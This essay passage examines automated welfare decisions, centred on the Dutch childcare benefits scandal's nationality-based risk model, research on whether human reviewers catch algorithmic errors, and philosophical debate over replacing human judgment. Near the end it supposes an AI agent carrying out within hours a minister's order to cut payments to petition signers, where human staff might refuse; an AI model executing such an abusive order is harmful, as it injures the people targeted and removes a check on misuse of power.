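One of the model's indicators recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A parent with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch, while a parent with only Moroccan nationality did not and received a higher score. The indicator alone could never put a file in the top group. Staff had included it because they had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality, and because of the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

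A deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. The department kept using it for childcare benefit until October 2018, then dropped it because it no longer helped predict mistakes.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and that the department could have used less intrusive information. It also objected that, outside the model, the department had kept unnecessary records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and had used nationality when searching for organised fraud. The regulator later fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros.

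Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) goes further and describes the model as racial profiling. It also argues that using a self-learning system whose workings were hidden from the civil servants who relied on it was incompatible with the rule of law.

Between 2014 and 2019, reviewers examined about 79,000 people's applications for childcare or rent benefit after the model had selected them, according to a later letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022). Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. This is partly innocent, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so have the most to repay if something is wrong. The letter also disclosed a second indicator linked to nationality, which measured how long someone had had a Dutch citizen service number. According to the department's own documents,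 its purpose was to find out how long the person had been in the country.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

The model did not determine how much parents had to repay. Suppose a year of childcare cost 10,000 euros and a mother's benefit covered 9,000, but she paid the nursery only 800 of the remaining 1,000. Before December 2019, she would have had to repay all 9,000 euros, even though the money had already gone to the nursery. Under the method the government adopted that month, her benefit would have been 90 per cent of the 9,800 euros the nursery received, or 8,820 euros, so she would have repaid 180.

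Officials called this the "all or nothing" approach. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, found that they had chosen it themselves. In 2009 the government's lawyer advised that the authority could reduce the benefit instead of cancelling it, and described the stricter reading as merely "arguable". The authority chose the stricter reading. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that reading until October 2019, and each ruling gave officials another reason to think they had no alternative.

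If the authority labelled a parent as having acted with malice or gross negligence, it refused her a repayment plan suited to her income. The mother in the example would have had to pay 375 euros a month for two years, and if she could not, the authority might have seized her car or forced the sale of her home. Officials often applied the label without examining the person's conduct. Amnesty International describes a rule under which the authority automatically applied it to people it already regarded as fraudsters if they owed more than 3,000 euros.

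The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected their childcare provider of fraud. Senior officials referred to an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80 per cent of the parents were in the wrong and accepted the effect on the other 20 per cent. Nobody had figures to support that assumption. In the CAF 11 case, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the provider, but the authority kept treating the provider's customers as suspects. Managers also had a financial reason to be strict, because the department received 25 million euros for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect awards.

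The unequal chance of being checked, and the delays and demands for documents that followed, can be traced to the model. The size of the debts, the refusal of repayment plans and the mass stoppages came from the law and the people enforcing it. The two kinds of harm overlapped, because parents selected by the model were then checked under the all-or-nothing approach. The department also passed risk scores to a team that helped start group investigations, something the government denied until April 2022. Nobody has established how many families suffered because of the model. The 2020 inquiry had no mandate to examine risk profiles, and Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to them.

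A more accurate model would not have solved the problem and might have made it worse. If it had found every missing signature, reviewers would have sent more demands for the full amount.

Official bodies later put most of the blame above the level of the reviewers. The 2020 inquiry criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. A second inquiry, published as the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found structural faults in how agencies selected people for checks and warned that the conditions behind the scandal still existed. The Venice Commission (2021), which advises European governments on constitutional law, also found failures in all branches of government but thought the rule of law had eventually worked.

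Efforts to repair the harm have also led to mistakes. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) cites a report by the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The ministry said it could not confirm a number without reassessing every file. A court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised that ruling with the government in December, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

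### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human review can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to depart from a system's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. He argued that all of them relied on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggested people could not do reliably.

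Green's second argument is that adopting such a rule anyway can make a flawed system easier to defend. An agency might struggle to justify a risk score that is often wrong or biased, but with a reviewer in place, it can reply that the score is only advice and that a trained professional always decides. The public then accepts a system it might otherwise have rejected. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who failed to catch the error, making that official what Elish called a "moral crumple zone".

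The Dutch case fits the first half of this argument well. In its letters, the government repeatedly and correctly pointed out that staff, not the model, always made the decisions, but this did not help a parent whom the model had selected partly because of her nationality. The second half fits less well, because the inquiries mostly blamed ministers, senior officials, legislators and judges.

Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that experiments support the kind of review it proposes. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the reviewer and let the system decide. His standard is demanding, and a critic could say that nobody asks for similar proof before an agency appoints a new manager or introduces a new form. But an agency that justifies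 a system by saying that people will catch its mistakes has made a factual claim that it can test at modest cost.

### Do officials defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of paying attention to other information. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid noticed 97 per cent of the events they were supposed to report. Those with an aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events that it did not flag, although the gauges showed everything they needed.

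Another problem is selective adherence, in which an official follows a system's advice when it matches a stereotype about the affected person's group and is more likely to ignore it when it doesn't. The official may reject advice often enough to look independent and still treat people unfairly.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other information that cast doubt on it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904, gave the same result, but participants were more willing to act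 on a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal had dominated the news, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but the civil servants may also have given the answers they knew they should give, or their training may always have made them more careful than the public. We cannot distinguish between these explanations with an experiment done at a single point in time.

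In a 2019 study of American risk scores, Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's score made better predictions than those who did not, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. They could not tell how accurate the algorithm's predictions or their own were. The score also raised their estimates of risk more for black defendants than for white ones.

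Their 2021 experiment, with 2,140 people, found a subtler effect, which was that seeing a risk score changed how much participants cared about risk. Deciding whether to release a defendant before trial involves weighing the risk of a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Participants who saw a score gave more weight to differences in risk, and this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. When participants decided on government loans for home improvements, the score made them more cautious. That shift reduced lending by 8.3 per cent, although no legislature had voted for a stricter loan policy and no one had told the participants to apply one.

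The strongest evidence about real decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, led by the statistician Kosuke Imai. Staff calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment for people who had been arrested, and the court showed it to the judge in a randomly chosen half of the cases. In a 2023 analysis of 1,891 cases, Imai and his colleagues found that seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did after release. There were tentative signs that it led the judge to treat women more leniently and men with high scores more strictly. Racial differences hardly changed.

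In a later analysis of the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. They also calculated that decisions based on the score alone or a language model alone would have been worse than the judge's.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. They found that people were no more likely to follow the machine's advice, but people could still rely far too heavily on both. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, which is closer to the choice an agency faces when deciding whether to buy a system.

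Another difference is that Green and Chen's participants had a short description of each defendant and no experience of the courts, while a judge in Dane County had a police statement, arguments from both sides and years of practice. One more number may therefore have added little to what the judge already knew.

A technical fault once gave some families incorrect scores in Allegheny County's child-protection system, and the staff who took calls about possible abuse did not know. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that these workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong than when it was right, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had good reasons to doubt a score that did not fit this information.

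The same workers also reduced a racial gap in referrals for investigation. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of the workers' decisions with what the algorithm would have done alone. The algorithm would have referred black children more often than white children by a margin of 20 per cent, and the workers reduced the margin to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, by contrast, after the state began recommending release without cash bail for defendants with low and moderate risk scores, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Discretion to override a system can therefore reduce discrimination or add to it, depending on who uses it and what they know.

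The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers correct a discriminatory AI system. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants used a system that discriminated by gender, and others used one designed to be fair. The two groups followed the recommendations equally often, and human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions were less biased with the fair system, although participants' own prejudices still affected them. The participants worked in the private sector, but their tasks closely resemble an official's choice between applicants for a job scheme or a grant.

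### Two minutes and twenty-four seconds

Most experiments give participants as much time as they want. An official who receives 200 flagged files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, even if she does nothing else. In that time she might check that a name and a sum match, but she could not ask an employer when it paid someone's wages, which is how the official in the housing-benefit case could have discovered the mistake. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the agency needs more than eight officials to review the 200 files in a day, and hiring them might cost more than the software saves.

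From 2014, a computer at Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, and did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Staff said they lacked time and worried about how supervisors would react, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were.

The rate alone does not show whether staff were careful. A low rate like this may mean that the computer was usually right, and a higher rate may include rejections of correct flags. Suppose 20 of the 200 flags are wrong and the official rejects 20. If she rejects the 20 wrong ones, she removes every error. If she picks at random, she will on average reject two wrong flags and 18 correct ones, leaving 36 mistakes instead of 20. To tell careful review from random rejection, the agency would have to re-examine a random sample of files or slip in some files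 with known errors. Airports similarly test screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray scans.

Reviewers are less likely to notice a system's mistakes when the system is more reliable, though it also makes fewer of them. An official who checks 200 flags a day will meet 20 errors a day if one flag in ten is wrong, which gives her good reason to stay alert. If one in a thousand is wrong, she will meet an error about once a week, after confirming hundreds of correct flags. In a 2010 review of decades of research on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both experts and beginners became complacent, and that practice and instructions were not enough to prevent it.

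### Reviewing language models

Most of these experiments used a score or a one-word recommendation. Studies since 2025 have begun to test advice from language models and find stronger effects on people's decisions than the Dutch and Wisconsin experiments did.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some modelled on racial biases found in real language models. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, people chose white, black, Hispanic and Asian candidates equally often. When the system strongly favoured one group, people favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The recommendations affected even some people who thought them poor.

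Training in the use of AI did not protect doctors in Pakistan from errors in its advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of this training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

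The study with the setting most like a benefits office involved caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Jennah Gosciak and colleagues asked them difficult questions about the programme's rules, with or without suggestions from a chatbot. Caseworkers answered 49 per cent correctly on their own, and the most accurate chatbots raised this by 27 percentage points. But on the easier questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. Caseworkers also rejected much correct advice, because the most accurate chatbots were right at least 96 per cent of the time, yet caseworkers who used them answered only about three quarters of the questions correctly. Caseworkers in the same office can therefore trust a chatbot too much on some questions and too little on others, and telling them to be more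 sceptical would reduce the first mistake but increase the second.

Language models create a further difficulty when they also prepare the evidence. An official who doubts a risk score can open the file and form her own view. But if a model summarises the file and leaves out the payslip that explains a double wage payment, the summary may still look complete and support the recommendation. The agency probably bought the model to save her from reading the original documents, but she can discover the omission only by reading them.

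Reviewers of AI agents may stop approving individual steps. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed is a sensible way to supervise programming, because programmers can usually see quickly whether their code runs. But an official whose agent sends an unjustified demand may not find out until the claimant appeals, if she ever does.

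### When reviewers made a difference

Reviewers corrected errors most convincingly in Allegheny County, where they had information that did not come from the algorithm. For the housing-benefit official, the equivalent would be the original payslips and the employer's telephone number. A second score from the same supplier, or a longer explanation of the first, would leave her relying on the system she is supposed to check.

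It also helps if people think about a case before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and an explanation straight away. But they still sometimes followed it, and participants least liked the versions that worked best, so officials with a backlog may try to avoid them.

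Disagreeing with the system must not take the reviewer much more effort than agreeing. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check in a labelling task. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, which made them more likely to accept wrong ones. Many agencies create the same incentive by requiring a written justification from staff who reject a flag but only a click from those who confirm it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive, though it would take more time.

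Reviewers also need to know when they are allowed to disagree. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they had put their employer's interests before fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. A Dutch reviewer had a clear rule but too little freedom to depart from it. Even if she had known everything about the model, the all-or-nothing approach would still have required her to reclaim a year's benefit over a small unpaid sum.

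None of these conditions would reliably reveal discrimination that appears only across thousands of files. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, reviewers followed the fair and unfair versions of the system alike, and the final decisions became less biased when the researchers changed the system. The Dutch data protection authority confirmed how the model used nationality by demanding its scorecards, which listed the points for each indicator and were not available to the reviewers.

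## If a machine decides more accurately, why keep human judgment?

Reviewers often miss a system's mistakes, and some replace correct answers with wrong ones. An agency might conclude that claimants would be better off without human reviewers. Suppose staff at a benefits office decide 100,000 claims a year and get 10 per cent wrong, while a system would get 4 per cent wrong. Leaving the decisions to staff would then mean 6,000 more wrong decisions every year. Some of the people affected will fall behind on their rent, and anyone who defends human judgment should be able to justify it to them.

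The 6,000 is a net figure, because the office and the system will not make all the same mistakes. If both get the same 1,000 claims wrong, the system avoids 9,000 of the office's mistakes and adds 3,000 of its own. Those 3,000 people have a grievance against the switch, but three times as many have one against leaving the decisions to the office.

### Judging by results

Instrumentalists doubt that anyone could give the 6,000 a good explanation. In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, the American philosopher Richard Arneson applies their view to whole governments. He holds that when a democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative.

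Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, stresses that the right government is the one with better results than the available alternatives. An undemocratic government for Canada could have miserable results and still be the right one if every other available government would do slightly worse. Arneson doesn't think Canada is in that position, and he agrees, with qualifications, that legitimate governments today must be democratic, but he thinks this requirement depends on how well democracies perform.

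Instrumentalism also leaves open what counts as a good result, which could be welfare, a fair distribution of resources, or people treating one another as equals. Arneson imagines a leader without rivals who uses that position to keep everyone else on equal terms. He contrasts this with a democracy, modelled on mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, in which a permanent Protestant majority votes to subordinate Catholics. Someone who values social equality could reasonably prefer the leader.

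Arneson's reasoning applies easily to software in a benefits office, although that is not its subject. If officials have the right to decide because they decide well, they lose that right when something else decides better. People already accept this for many tasks. For example, they expect a laboratory to measure a patient's blood sugar with an instrument, and they don't think a technician's estimate by eye would show the patient more respect.

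A careful instrumentalist would still consider the loss of experienced staff that Schmitz and Bryson warn about, not just one year's error rate. The risk of that loss is a reason to keep some experienced staff, but it doesn't give a claimant the right to have one of them decide her case.

### How good are human decisions?

Asylum decisions in American courts have depended heavily on which judge hears the case, although defenders of human judgment tend to picture an attentive official who weighs each case on its merits. In "Refugee Roulette" (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in Miami had granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another judge in the same building to 88 per cent. The court generally assigned cases at random, so differences between the applicants cannot explain a gap that size. In 2016 the Government Accountability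 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that a typical applicant's chances still differed by roughly 50 percentage points depending on the judge.

At least one of the two Miami judges must have been getting many cases wrong. The study can't show which, because nobody systematically records what happens to the people a country sends back. A system trained on past rulings would treat similar applicants alike, which would be fairer, but it might do so by applying the average of the judges' mistakes to everyone.

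Researchers can measure accuracy more directly in bail decisions, where they can check whether released defendants returned to court, but they cannot see what jailed defendants would have done. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) worked around this problem with records from New York City, where some judges released far more people than others although they saw similar defendants. They had a model choose which of the people released by lenient judges to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, so that they could compare the two. Their simulations suggested that the model could reduce failures to return to court by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing those failures.

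Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. For 90 per cent of the judges, overriding made decisions less accurate than following the algorithm would have, and most did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have overreacted less to dramatic events. A court could let only those judges override the algorithm, if it could identify them and was willing to tell the other judges that they could not.

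Machines are not always more accurate, and in Dane County the judge did better than the risk score. That score is a simple count of points, whereas the New York model was trained on hundreds of thousands of cases, so the record of one is weak evidence about the other.

Newer comparisons test legal reasoning instead of prediction. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The judges had responded to how sympathetic the defendant was and hardly at all to precedent, while the model did the opposite. In a 2026 follow-up about a car accident, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Current models are considerably stronger than both.

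A defender of human judgment should therefore assume that the hypothetical 4 per cent is achievable for many routine decisions and that the system's lead will grow.

### A right to a good machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq looks for a principle that would entitle people to a human decision and does not find one. He begins by asking what the right would guarantee. People choose a system's data and goals, so every machine decision already involves human decisions. The right must therefore be to have a person consider the case after the machine has.

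Huq then examines the possible grounds for a right to a human decision. Across the whole population, the machine will often be more accurate. People may want to take part in decisions about them, but the law lets them do so less often than the ideal suggests, and a hearing before a hurried official can be bewildering. Machines may judge people by group statistics, but officials do that too. If automation gives the state too much power over individuals, a right that each of them must exercise alone is a weak remedy.

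Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for housing assistance. It took one conscientious official to discover that the system had flagged her in error. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq warns that individual appeals can also add mistakes. If mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades, fallible human reviewers may raise marks that were correct. He would rather examine how the tool performs as a whole.

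That warning is fair for exam grades, but people on benefits are not known to appeal too often. An agency could also hear Taylor's appeal and then check whether the same fault had affected anyone else.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. Besides giving scores that are accurate as probabilities, so that a score of 0.82 is right 82 times in 100, the system must not rely on flawed data, must meet industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. People must be able to enforce these requirements in court. Huq would not use machines for moral judgments or for decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict. Within those limits, he thinks it can be a mistake to insist on human decisions. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good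 at locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* draws the same lesson from Huq's article and adds that the public, which now tends to prefer human decisions, may one day call for AI to make them. The right Huq proposes would still leave people with much of the responsibility. Someone at the agency would have to defend the model's training data in court, and would need the power to fix whatever the court found wrong.

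Cary Coglianese, who defended delegating decisions to algorithms in a 2017 article with David Lehr, thinks existing American administrative law can accommodate most such delegation. One legal test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The test requires courts to weigh how much is at stake for the person, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and how far further safeguards would help, and what those safeguards would cost the government. A system that errs in 4 per cent of cases looks better on this test than an office that errs in 10 per cent. In "Administrative Law in the Automated State" (2021), Coglianese suggested that algorithms might even follow the wishes of elected bodies more faithfully than officials do, but his main worry was that an automated government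 would have less empathy.

He is probably right about the law, but the test in *Mathews* largely assumes what instrumentalists want to prove. As the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in the year of the ruling, the test considers only how well procedures prevent errors. If a human decision is worth having for some other reason, a court applying that test would give its loss little weight.

### Knowing better and being in charge

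One reason concerns authority. The philosopher David Estlund answers people who claim power because they know more: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that political power must be justifiable to every reasonable point of view. Rule by the best educated would fail this test, because a reasonable person could suspect that this group shares a hidden bias that does more harm than its education does good. The suspicion only has to be reasonable, not correct, because the educated would be asking others to give up their equal standing in return for better results that those others have grounds to doubt.

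It is less clear that Estlund's objection works against a machine. In "Why not Rule by Algorithms?", an essay in the Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) issue, Zsolt Kapelner imagines a cluster of programs that makes all political decisions without human supervision and has no will of its own. Citizens could reasonably doubt its results, but they can reasonably doubt democracy's too. The objection depended on some people ruling over others, and under these programs nobody would.

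Kapelner still rejects the arrangement because it would make citizens less free. Suppose a scientist implants a chip in your brain that chooses your career at random, and then never sees you again. Nobody controls you, but you have lost some freedom because what you want no longer affects your career. Citizens would lose freedom in the same way if programs set the rules they live under together without involving them.

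This reply does not weaken as systems improve, since Kapelner assumes that the programs govern well. But it protects citizens' control over laws and institutions. If parliament writes the benefit rules and can replace the system that applies them, a voter has about as much influence as she had when clerks applied them. Estlund and Kapelner therefore give everyone a reason to insist that elected people choose the system and can remove it, but they give the 6,000 no reason to prefer the clerks. In practice, Kapelner's programs without masters would also have owners and engineers, and Estlund's question applies fully to them.

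### Accurate according to whom?

An error rate of 4 per cent means something only if someone can tell which decisions were wrong. This is easy in the case of the claimant with the double wage payment, because the payslips show when she earned the money, the statute specifies which month counts, and anyone who checks both will get the same sum. It is much harder to tell whether an official who refused to waive a debt on grounds of hardship made an error.

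Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be quantified, and that this changes the decision itself. For example, an agency can make "hardship" measurable by redefining it as an income below a certain line, which a system could then apply almost perfectly. The system would refuse a woman just above the line who pays for her mother's care, and that refusal would count as correct.

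Mistakes also differ in kind. Suppose 7,000 of the office's 10,000 mistakes are payments to people who did not qualify, and 3,000 are wrongful refusals. A system that makes 500 wrongful payments and 3,500 wrongful refusals has the promised error rate of 4 per cent. It saves a great deal of public money but turns away 500 more people who were entitled to help than the office did. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to refuse someone in need than to pay someone who does not qualify. Greater accuracy cannot settle that question, because accuracy gives both kinds of mistake the same weight.

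Kapelner rightly points out that some answers to questions of value are worse than others, and gives the basic aims of Nazi Germany as an example. But even after the terrible answers are ruled out, decent people will still disagree about many of the rest. The federal judges who followed the law 52 per cent of the time may have been careless, or may have thought the rule produced an unfair result in the case before them. A legislature that wanted a strict rule would call their departures from it errors, while one that had deliberately left judges some freedom might not.

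In 2020, Huq could exclude moral judgments on the ground that machines were unable to make them. Language models now discuss hardship and fairness competently, often more patiently than an official, so the exclusion needs a different basis. Christiano's argument that citizens can see they have an equal vote is a better one. It applies to general trade-offs, such as how many wrongful refusals to risk, and to the discretion that a legislature deliberately leaves open. Once elected representatives have decided both, a system may well apply the result better than an office would.

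### The same mistake everywhere

More accurate decisions can still leave more people rejected everywhere they apply. Suppose a city has three housing associations, each of which wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants, for unrelated reasons. If 100,000 qualified people apply to all three, about one in 1,000, or 100 people, will be rejected by every association. Now suppose all three buy the same system, which wrongly rejects only 4 per cent but rejects the same people each time. Each association is now more accurate, but the number of qualified people rejected by all three rises to 4,000.

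Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022) that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when one algorithm's quirks shut the same people out of a whole range of opportunities. They do not think an arbitrary decision always wrongs the person it affects. An employer who turns someone down for a silly reason does limited harm if other employers have different silly reasons. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to algorithmic decisions.

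Buying models from different suppliers may not do much to prevent shared errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

A benefits agency has no competitors, so rejected claimants can't apply elsewhere, though they can appeal or apply again next year. A different official might see a rejected file differently, while the same system will probably reject it again. A tribunal that uses the same model to summarise the file may repeat the mistake and so appear to confirm the decision. On the other hand, one repair to the system can correct all its similar errors at once, whereas mistakes made by many officials have many different causes and are harder to correct together.

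This reply supports getting an independent second opinion, which need not come from a person. It also weakens as systems improve. If the shared system in the housing example wrongly rejected only one qualified applicant in 1,000, it would shut out 100 people, no more than the three associations shut out when deciding separately.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

Some philosophers find something lacking in a machine's decision even when it is exactly what human experts would have decided. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that people who receive a life sentence, or learn that nobody will pay for the treatment that could save them, deserve to have the decision made, and told to them, by someone who appreciates what it means for their particular life. Otherwise they do not receive what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are due simply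 because they are persons.

Susienka is mainly concerned with the duties a judge already has to the defendant in the courtroom, as a doctor has to a patient. Neither can fulfil those duties by passing on a machine's result. This matters more to her than finding someone to blame, since the machine may not have made a mistake. She also worries about how handing over decisions affects the people who do it. Having to impose a harsh sentence in person keeps reminding a judge to ask whether the law should allow it, and a society that stops making such decisions may lose the habit of asking.

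Huq has a good reply for ordinary welfare cases. An applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger, who may also dislike her, examine her failings, and she may feel more respected by a machine that does not judge her character. An official who spends two minutes on each file is not taking much moral responsibility for the decision either, and Susienka doubts that having a person sign off on a machine's result would be enough.

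Her argument is more persuasive about the decisions she has in mind, which concern liberty, health and close relationships. Making machines more accurate or better at explaining themselves would not answer it, because a machine could be right and explain itself perfectly without a person having taken on the decision. She believes that AI cannot take on a decision because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability. Philosophers dispute how far that is true and whether it will remain so. But she adds that even a machine that could take on a decision would not have the obligations that people have to one another, and this does not depend on what machines are like inside.

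It is much harder to say how many mistakes such respect is worth. A man who goes to prison because the judge misread the evidence would surely have preferred a correct acquittal from a machine. Susienka accepts that AI will sometimes be the best option, and she would not stop people from choosing an AI judge. Someone might choose one, for instance, because the courts have a history of bias against people like them. Her position lets a person claim or give up a human decision, which seems more respectful than imposing a less accurate judge on a defendant for the sake of his own dignity.

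### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a more political reason. They think that in a democracy, people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgment. Jurors who convict a neighbour know that a jury may one day try them, so citizens judge one another as part of governing themselves. Because a machine never faces trial, they suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

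Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that being able to imagine oneself on trial makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. A system could reduce the debts of everyone who meets certain conditions, but it would be following a generous rule. Mercy, as they understand it, comes from someone who could have been in the other person's place. Huq objects that nobody has a right to mercy, which makes it an odd foundation for a right to a human judge. This seems correct, though a legislature could still leave room for mercy without giving anyone a right to it.

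The philosopher and lawyer Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi questions whether it matters in itself that judges could change places with the people they judge. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) argues that this serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve by other means. Human judges may need to share the risk of punishment because otherwise they might impose it too readily. A machine without a temper or a career may not need that restraint.

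Many decisions that people make now also fail to meet the ideal of role-reversal. An American immigration judge will never have to ask the United States for asylum, and an official with a permanent post may never claim the benefit she administers. The ideal fits criminal juries well, but it gives the weakest reason for keeping human judgment in asylum courts, where the evidence of human inconsistency is among the worst.

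### An answer to the 6,000

If the 6,000 lost money because clerks made mistakes in applying a settled rule to payroll records, a defender of human judgment cannot adequately justify those losses to them and should let the system apply the rule. The defender can still hold that people must stay responsible, since a senior official who can test and correct the system may have more control over 100,000 claims than the clerks did.

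The answer is different if deciding the claims required discretion, because someone has to define an error before anyone can count 6,000 of them. An agency that presents such a figure should have to say who chose the definition. If the supplier chose it, the agency has let a company make policy.

The hardest cases are imprisonment, removing a child from their family and refusing asylum, because the reasons for having a person decide are strongest there and mistakes do the most damage. A defender of human judgment can still try to reduce the mistakes. A court could use a system to detect when a judge is about to refuse someone whom most other judges would have accepted, and send the case to a second judge. The applicant in Miami who was assigned the 5 per cent judge would then have had another chance, and any refusal would still have come from a person. If the system remained clearly more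 accurate than both judges together, the respect shown by having a person decide would be a poor reason to send her back to people who might kill her. The court could still require a person to make every refusal, but if it trusted the system that much, it should let the system grant asylum without a person's approval.

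## Do officials who can refuse orders protect democracy?

The case for letting a more accurate system decide depends on the government wanting correct decisions. Suppose a minister tells the benefits agency to stop paying everyone who signed a petition against the government. To do this by hand, dozens of staff would have to match names, freeze payments and handle complaints. Some might refuse, one might leak the order to a newspaper, and others might work so slowly that a court had time to step in. An AI agent with access to the petition and the payment register could finish within hours. Human staff who are reluctant to carry out such an order may therefore protect the public, even if a machine would usually make better decisions.

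### Conscience or control

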